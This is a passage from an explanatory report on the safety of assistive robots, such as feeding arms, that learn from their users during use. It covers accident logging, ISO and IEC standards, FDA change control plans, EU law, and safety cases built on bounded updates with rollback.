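| The exact model and personal settings, saved in a form that can run again | The version from after Tuesday's supper | Which learnt behaviour was in use? |
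| Earlier feedback, who gave it, and the update that followed | 40 presses by the carer while the user leaned forward | Where did the wrong lesson come from? |
| What the user really wanted | To cough, not to eat | Was the inference wrong? |

Engineers could then replay the signals through earlier versions of the model. If the version from a week earlier would have kept the fork away, the updates since then changed the outcome. They could also retrain the model without the carer's 40 presses. If the retrained version kept the fork away, those presses would be the likely source of the mistake. A clinician would still have to judge whether the mouthful caused the choking.

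The last row, the user's intent, is the hardest to fill in because somebody has to ask the user soon after the event, through a signal that the user controls well. If the user cannot answer, the log should record the intent as unknown. Any guess by a carer should appear under the carer's name, because the carer may have given the misleading feedback.

The robot also needs a rule for when to save its recordings. Keeping every sound and image from someone's home would be a serious intrusion, so the robot could overwrite them every few minutes unless someone pressed stop, the force limit tripped or a person reported a problem. But a user who cannot press stop might set off none of these triggers. Saving recordings of a few randomly chosen deliveries each week, with the user's consent, would reveal some of the misreadings that nobody reported. Counting all deliveries would supply the number of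 uses, which MAUDE lacks.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

None of the injuries described above is a confirmed case of harm from a robot that learnt from its user during use. This may be partly because such robots are still rare outside research, and partly because nobody recognised the cause. If such learning injured 200 people a year, one in ten of those injuries were reported, and one report in twenty had enough detail to show that the robot had misread its user's feedback, the regulator would receive an average of one recognisable case a year. In any given year, there would be a 37% chance of receiving none.

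If better logs let investigators recognise the cause in half of the reports, the average would rise to ten recognisable cases a year. The chance of a year with no such cases would then be less than one in 20,000, so finding none would be strong evidence that fewer than 200 injuries had actually occurred.

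## Standards, regulation and safety cases for a robot that keeps changing

Before a robot goes on sale, its manufacturer has to show that the design is safe, and most of the evidence comes from tests of one version. A robot that learns from its user may differ from the tested version within a day of use. Two feeding arms of the same model may also behave quite differently after a month with different people, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the other.

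A manufacturer can seek approval for how the robot will change as well as for the robot itself. It can also keep the robot's learning from changing the parts that prevent injury, so that they stay as the regulator reviewed them. Existing rules push manufacturers towards combining the two, although few of them mention learning during use.

### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and its current edition dates from 2019. It prescribes a process rather than a maximum level of risk:

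1. The manufacturer defines the intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards and works out which sequences of events could lead to harm.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
3. It compares each risk with criteria that it set in advance.
4. It reduces unacceptable risks, by safer design where possible, then by protective measures such as a force limit, and lastly by warnings and training.
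5. It judges whether the overall risk that remains is acceptable.
6. It collects information once the device is in use and revisits the earlier steps.

Learning disrupts the second step. In the choking accident imagined earlier, the manufacturer could have foreseen that the arm might mistake a cough for a request, and how severe the harm would be. But the probability depended on button presses that one carer made in one home, long after the manufacturer had estimated it.

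One solution is to estimate the risk of the worst version of the robot that learning could produce, and to restrict learning until that version is acceptable. The order of preference in step 4 favours this solution and puts warnings last. A warning in the manual that the arm may mistake a cough for a request does little to protect a user who cannot move away.

ISO 14971 has no separate rules for devices that learn during use. Step 6, in which the manufacturer collects complaints and revises its risk estimates, applies to these devices, but it may take months, while a feeding robot can change its behavior at every meal.

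### Standards for particular kinds of robot

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. The current edition (ISO, 2014) has a clause on hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. BSI, the British standards body, advises manufacturers to assess such hazards for each model of robot. BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* describes a companion guide that includes ways to test how reliable the decisions are and advice on selecting test samples. Test results from a few robot arms off the production line apply to the others only while all the arms behave alike.

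ISO put the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), to a vote as a draft in August 2024 and still listed it as a final draft in June 2026. The 2024 draft has manufacturers decide how reliable a safety function must be by considering the severity of harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. Someone who cannot turn their head has almost no chance of avoiding a fork, so basing the estimate on an average adult would set the required reliability too low. The draft also defines a low-power wearable robot as one that its user can overpower, so whether a robot qualifies depends on the user's strength as much as on the motors.

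The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for rehabilitation robots is IEC 80601-2-78. The current version, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2024), applies to medical robots that physically interact with patients to assess, restore or compensate for impaired movement, so it could cover a feeding arm as well as an exoskeleton. It excludes powered prostheses and electric wheelchairs, which have their own standards. Its guidance includes diagrams of control shared between patient and robot, with or without an operator such as a therapist, and examples of how people lose track of what a robot is doing. IEC (2024) lists a revision as in development.

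IEC 80601-2-77 is the equivalent standard for surgical robots. It covers equipment that a surgeon directs, so it focuses on hazards such as unintended movement of an instrument.

| Standard | Robots covered | Current edition | Closest subject to learning during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | 2014; replacement still a final draft in June 2026 | Incorrect autonomous decisions |
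| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | 2019, amended in 2023 | Unintended movement |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Medical robots for impaired movement | 2019, amended in 2024 | Shared control; controllers that respond to bodily measurements |

Neither the draft of ISO 13482 nor IEC 80601-2-78 has a clause devoted to learning during use. A manufacturer could meet every requirement on the day of sale but have little guidance on how to show that the robot still met them six months later.

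### The US plan for future changes

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes together with the device. The request is called a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it issued in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
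- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against limits set in advance, and deliver the update.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The guidance allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between devices to suit individual patients, so in principle a plan can cover a robot that adapts to each user. The device must keep its intended use, however, and the changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. A plan that lets the robot "learn whatever its user prefers" would be too vague. A plan that lets the software retune a gesture detector between meals, without altering the arm's force, speed or stopping distance, would have a better chance of being accepted. A change outside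 the plan may need a new application.

Testing is harder when each user gets a different update. If a manufacturer sends the same new model to every robot, it can first test that model on hundreds of people. A gesture detector tuned to one user can only be tested on that user, and the software has to run the test without an engineer. Users of FEAST, the Cornell feeding robot, gave at most five examples of movements that were not the gesture for each new gesture they added. Even if a detector correctly ignored all five, it could still respond wrongly to as many as 45% of such movements.

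The manufacturer could instead test the tuning procedure. If 300 people each tuned a detector and nobody ended up with an unsafe one, the procedure would probably fail fewer than 1% of similar people. That evidence would be much more useful to a regulator than five gestures from one user. But the trial would need 300 people with relevant impairments, and one of the largest tests of a feeding robot had only 13. It would also have to cover later updates, because a procedure that works at set-up may work less well after months of feedback.

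### EU law for three kinds of robot

EU law classifies a product largely by the purpose its manufacturer states. The Medical Device Regulation covers products intended to treat or compensate for an injury or disability, so it would normally apply to a feeding arm for disabled people, a rehabilitation exoskeleton and a surgical robot.

The risk class determines who checks the product. A feeding arm probably belongs in class I, the lowest, where manufacturers can usually certify their own products. Rehabilitation exoskeletons and surgical robots usually belong in class IIa or above, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess them.

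This difference also affects classification under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Learning software in an exoskeleton or surgical robot could therefore be high-risk. Similar software in a class I feeding arm probably would not be, even though the arm moves a fork towards someone who may be unable to turn away.

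The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products such as medical devices, and the earlier one to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment.

Unlike the robot standards, the Act directly addresses systems that keep learning after sale. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This would happen, for example, if a robotic arm kept bringing the wrong cup and recorded a preference for it each time the user gave up and accepted it. Like the US plan, the Act also lets a manufacturer describe future changes at the first assessment and then make them without another assessment.

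The Machinery Regulation is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The old directive and its standards did not provide for machine learning in safety-relevant functions, as Adler and Klaes (2022) pointed out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. The new regulation requires a machine whose behaviour evolves to stay within its defined task and range of movement, and requires that people be able to correct it at any time. An independent body must assess any safety function that itself evolves through machine learning, which gives manufacturers a good reason to use a fixed force limit instead of a learnt one.

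This regulation would be the main safety law for an exoskeleton sold to warehouse workers, or for an arm sold for fetching things from shelves, with no medical purpose. For a medical robot, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law, and machinery requirements apply where they are more specific.

### Arguing that a learning system is safe

Traditional safety standards assign each safety function an integrity level and list the engineering measures that go with it. Adler and Klaes argue that this approach does not suit machine learning. A function at the strictest level may fail no more than once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. They estimated in 2022 that learnt classifiers typically got between one in 10 and one in 1,000 cases wrong. A manufacturer that uses such a classifier has to explain how the rest of the robot makes the classifier's errors tolerable, and no standard list of measures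 can provide that explanation for every design.

Adler and Klaes propose that manufacturers write assurance cases. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. "The fork will not injure the user's mouth" is a claim, the results of force tests are evidence, and the argument is the reason those results are enough to support the claim.

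They also have authors look for reasons to doubt the case, called defeaters. A recorded cut to a user's lip would rebut the claim. Discovering that the engineers had tested only new force sensors would undercut it, because the claim might still be true but the evidence would no longer be sufficient. One of their templates, for systems that change over time, requires the developer to argue that the agreed changes are adequate, that they reach the system correctly, and that the tools for making changes are sound.

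The best-known method for the machine-learning part of a safety case is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, shown here for a detector that recognises when a user is asking for a bite:

1. **Scope.** The team decides what the detector must do to keep the whole robot safe, such as not mistaking a cough for a request.
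2. **Safety requirements.** It turns this into something measurable, such as a maximum rate of false detections.
3. **Data.** It specifies, collects and checks recordings of gestures, coughs, yawns and speech.
4. **Learning.** It trains the model and justifies its choices.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on data that played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model in the robot and tests them together.

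Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to software that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence for a single machine-learning component.

Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before use. When a feeding arm learns in someone's home, the user supplies the data, often without checking it, and software retrains the model, perhaps several times a week. Nobody could prepare all the evidence by hand after every update, so the developers would need to automate the tests and work out in advance which parts of the safety argument an update can affect.

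### A safety case for an artificial pancreas

The closest published example to a learning care robot is the artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, predicts how it will change and adjusts an insulin pump. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) wrote a template for the device's safety case and tried to supply some of the evidence.

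They split the argument into two claims: the dosing software is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and the predictions are accurate enough. They concentrated on the second. Throughout the safety case, they marked the points that depend on whether the device is meant for one patient or a whole population.

The safety case required three main kinds of evidence. The training data had to cover the intended patients and their range of ages, weights, meals, exercise and illness. The average prediction error had to be small. The predictions also had to be consistent with basic physiology, so that a large meal raises the predicted glucose and insulin lowers it.

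The team trained a small neural network on 20 simulated patients, after removing ten others whose records included impossible negative glucose values. The network's typical error was 3.03 milligrams per decilitre, well below the limit of 12. But 99.75% of the readings were in the normal range, so this figure is weak evidence of how the network handles dangerous highs and lows. The data also included no exercise.

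The physiological checks went much worse. The team used formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a given range, not just for tested examples. The network at first failed every property they checked, but some held after they narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds. One property was that a meal of a certain size should bring the predicted glucose above 200 half an hour later. This held when all the previous readings were exactly 180, but not when they could be anywhere from 180 to 183.

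A larger network passed that check but failed another that the small one had passed. Similarly, an update to a robot that keeps learning can repair one behaviour and break another, so the software should repeat all the safety checks after each update. That may be impractical, because although most of the team's checks were quick, one took 16 days on the larger network. Bagheri and colleagues list safety cases for models that learn during operation as an open research problem.

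### A worked case for a feeding arm

For a feeding arm that learns the gestures its user makes to ask for a bite, the top claim of the safety case might be: "The arm is acceptably safe for feeding this user solid food at home, while it learns the user's gestures, if the user is sitting upright and a carer is within call." The claim states these conditions because evidence from upright meals with a carer nearby would not support using the arm when the user is in bed or alone.

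| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed force limits hold whatever the arm learns | Proof that the learning software cannot change the limits; force tests with the worst possible commands; a sensor check before each meal | A gentle fork can still cause choking |
| Each update passes a test before use | Results on stored recordings; a trial with an empty gripper | Too few recordings, or recordings that no longer resemble the user |
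| The user can always stop the arm | This user's stopping times when rested, tired and chewing; a daily test of the button | A cough or spasm may prevent the signal |
| The software detects drift | Counts of bites the user sends away; regular repeats of the gesture test | A user who cannot object produces no count |

The first sub-claim is the strongest because, as with the safety filters discussed earlier, a test of the force limit remains valid after each update as long as the hardware works. Hawkins and colleagues note that a separate component without machine learning can reduce what the learnt component has to guarantee. The force limit makes a hard jab unlikely, but the other three sub-claims must cover the risk of a mouthful arriving during a cough.

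For the second sub-claim, the software might replay 300 recordings of the user coughing, yawning and talking, and reject any new detector that responds to even one of them. A detector that wrongly responds to 1% of such recordings on average would still pass 4.9% of the time. If the software proposed 90 such detectors in a month and tested each on fresh recordings, about four would pass by luck. The team could allow fewer updates or require more recordings, which the user would have to help make.

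The recordings also have to resemble real meals. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, stress that software reliability depends on how people use it. Suppose a detector responds wrongly 1% of the time when the user is quiet and 10% of the time when the user is talking. If the user talks for 10% of a meal, the overall error rate is 1.9%. If the same person talks for 60% of a family dinner, it rises to 6.4% with the same software.

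Some updates need a wider review than others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes updates that leave a component's agreed role intact, which may need only local checks, from those that invalidate claims elsewhere in the safety case. Making a detector more accurate at recognising the same open-mouth signal is probably an update of the first kind. If the detector starts to accept a lean of the head, the team must also check whether leaning brings the user's face closer to the fork and whether the user can still reach the stop button.

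Drift is a gradual change that makes the detector fit the user less well. The software could look for it by counting how often the user sends a bite away. At 15 bites a meal and three meals a day, a user eats 315 bites a week. If the user usually sends away 2% of bites, that is about six a week, and a change in the user's muscles that raised the share to 6% would make it about 19. An alarm set at 13 would go off by chance in about 1% of normal weeks and would catch the rise in about 94% of affected weeks. But the user would have to put up with about 19 unwanted approaches in a week before anybody could be sure of a problem.

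*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes using such monitoring to update confidence in a safety case. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. In its usual form, the uncertainty after *n* observations is 2 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 98 deliveries that the user wanted and none that they didn't, belief is 98% and uncertainty is 2%. But those deliveries tested the old detector. If none of them counts towards a new one, the uncertainty about it starts at 100%. Carrying over all the earlier confidence would assume that the update had changed nothing important.

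The weakest claim in the safety case is that the user can always stop the arm. At 45 bites a day, a false-detection rate of 1% would produce about 164 unwanted approaches a year. If the user could stop nine in ten of these, about 16 would remain. But that estimate assumes that the detector and the stop signal fail independently, and a cough might both trigger the detector and prevent the user from signalling. If half of the false detections happened during coughs, and the user could stop only one in five of the resulting approaches, about 74 would remain.

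The claim about drift has the same weakness, because a user who cannot stop the arm may not be able to send a bite away either. Users who trust the robot may also watch it less closely. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a safety case that relies on human oversight must account for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

The safety case would be stronger if the arm advanced only while the user kept signalling it to continue, such as by holding a switch or keeping their mouth open, instead of advancing until the user signalled it to stop. A cough would normally interrupt the signal and stop the arm. The signal would have to differ from anything the user does involuntarily, since a spasm could also hold down a switch. Some users would find it too tiring to keep signalling at every bite, and a slower approach with a carer watching might suit them better.

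### The case for freezing and the case for learning

The manufacturer could avoid many of these difficulties by letting the robot learn during set-up and then freezing what it has learned. A therapist could check the finished detector with the user, and every meal after that would add evidence about the same version. After an accident, investigators would know which software was in use. A hurried carer could not gradually teach the robot to rush the meal. Users would also have time to learn how the robot behaves and could anticipate its mistakes more easily.

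But the user would keep changing. Someone with a progressive disease may gradually lose the ability to open their mouth wide. A frozen detector would then miss more requests each month, and the user would have to strain to be noticed or go without food. Recovery can cause errors too, because a stroke patient who regains movement may start making expressions that the detector mistakes for requests. The evidence collected at set-up would still describe the software accurately, but it would no longer show how well the software works with this person.

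A frozen robot therefore still needs monitoring and occasional retuning. If a therapist can visit every few weeks, freezing the detector between visits is reasonable, and its errors will probably grow slowly. A user who waits six months for an appointment may be safer with a robot that adapts a little in the meantime.

When a robot should change its behaviour depends on the kind of robot. A surgical robot should not change its policy during an operation, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot benefit from adjustments to suit personal taste and a wrong cut may be irreversible. An exoskeleton can wait until the wearer sits down to change its gait. A feeding arm can adjust the pause between two bites with little danger, but a new gesture that brings the fork to the mouth needs a trial first.

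### Bounded updates with rollback

A middle course is to let the robot learn within fixed bounds and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case pattern for this approach. The pattern combines evidence that rollback works, comparisons between old and new versions, and performance measures that trigger an alert.

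During meals, the feeding arm's software would only collect examples. Between meals, it would use them to train a new detector, compare it with the current one on the stored recordings and let the user try it with an empty gripper. The user would then choose whether to adopt it. The user or carer could restore the previous detector at any time by pressing a button within reach.

The bounds should limit the total change since set-up, as well as the change in each update. If every update could make the detector 5% more sensitive, 20 updates could make it 2.65 times as sensitive, even though each change looked small. A user who needed to go beyond the total limit would see a therapist, who could check the new behaviour and set new bounds around it. Monitoring has to continue even when learning stays within its bounds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*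 (2025) describes a framework in which monitors check whether design assumptions still hold during use. One such assumption would be that the user can still press the stop button within two seconds.

Rolling back the model may not remove the cause of the problem. If the carer's mistaken button presses remain in the stored feedback, the next round of training will teach the robot the same error. The software therefore has to set aside the feedback used in the rejected update until somebody has reviewed it.

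An earlier version may also no longer suit the user. The detector from three months ago might not recognise someone whose mouth now opens only slightly. The robot needs a fallback that doesn't depend on learning, such as a large button and a slow approach. If the user can no longer press the button, the carer needs to be able to take over the meal.
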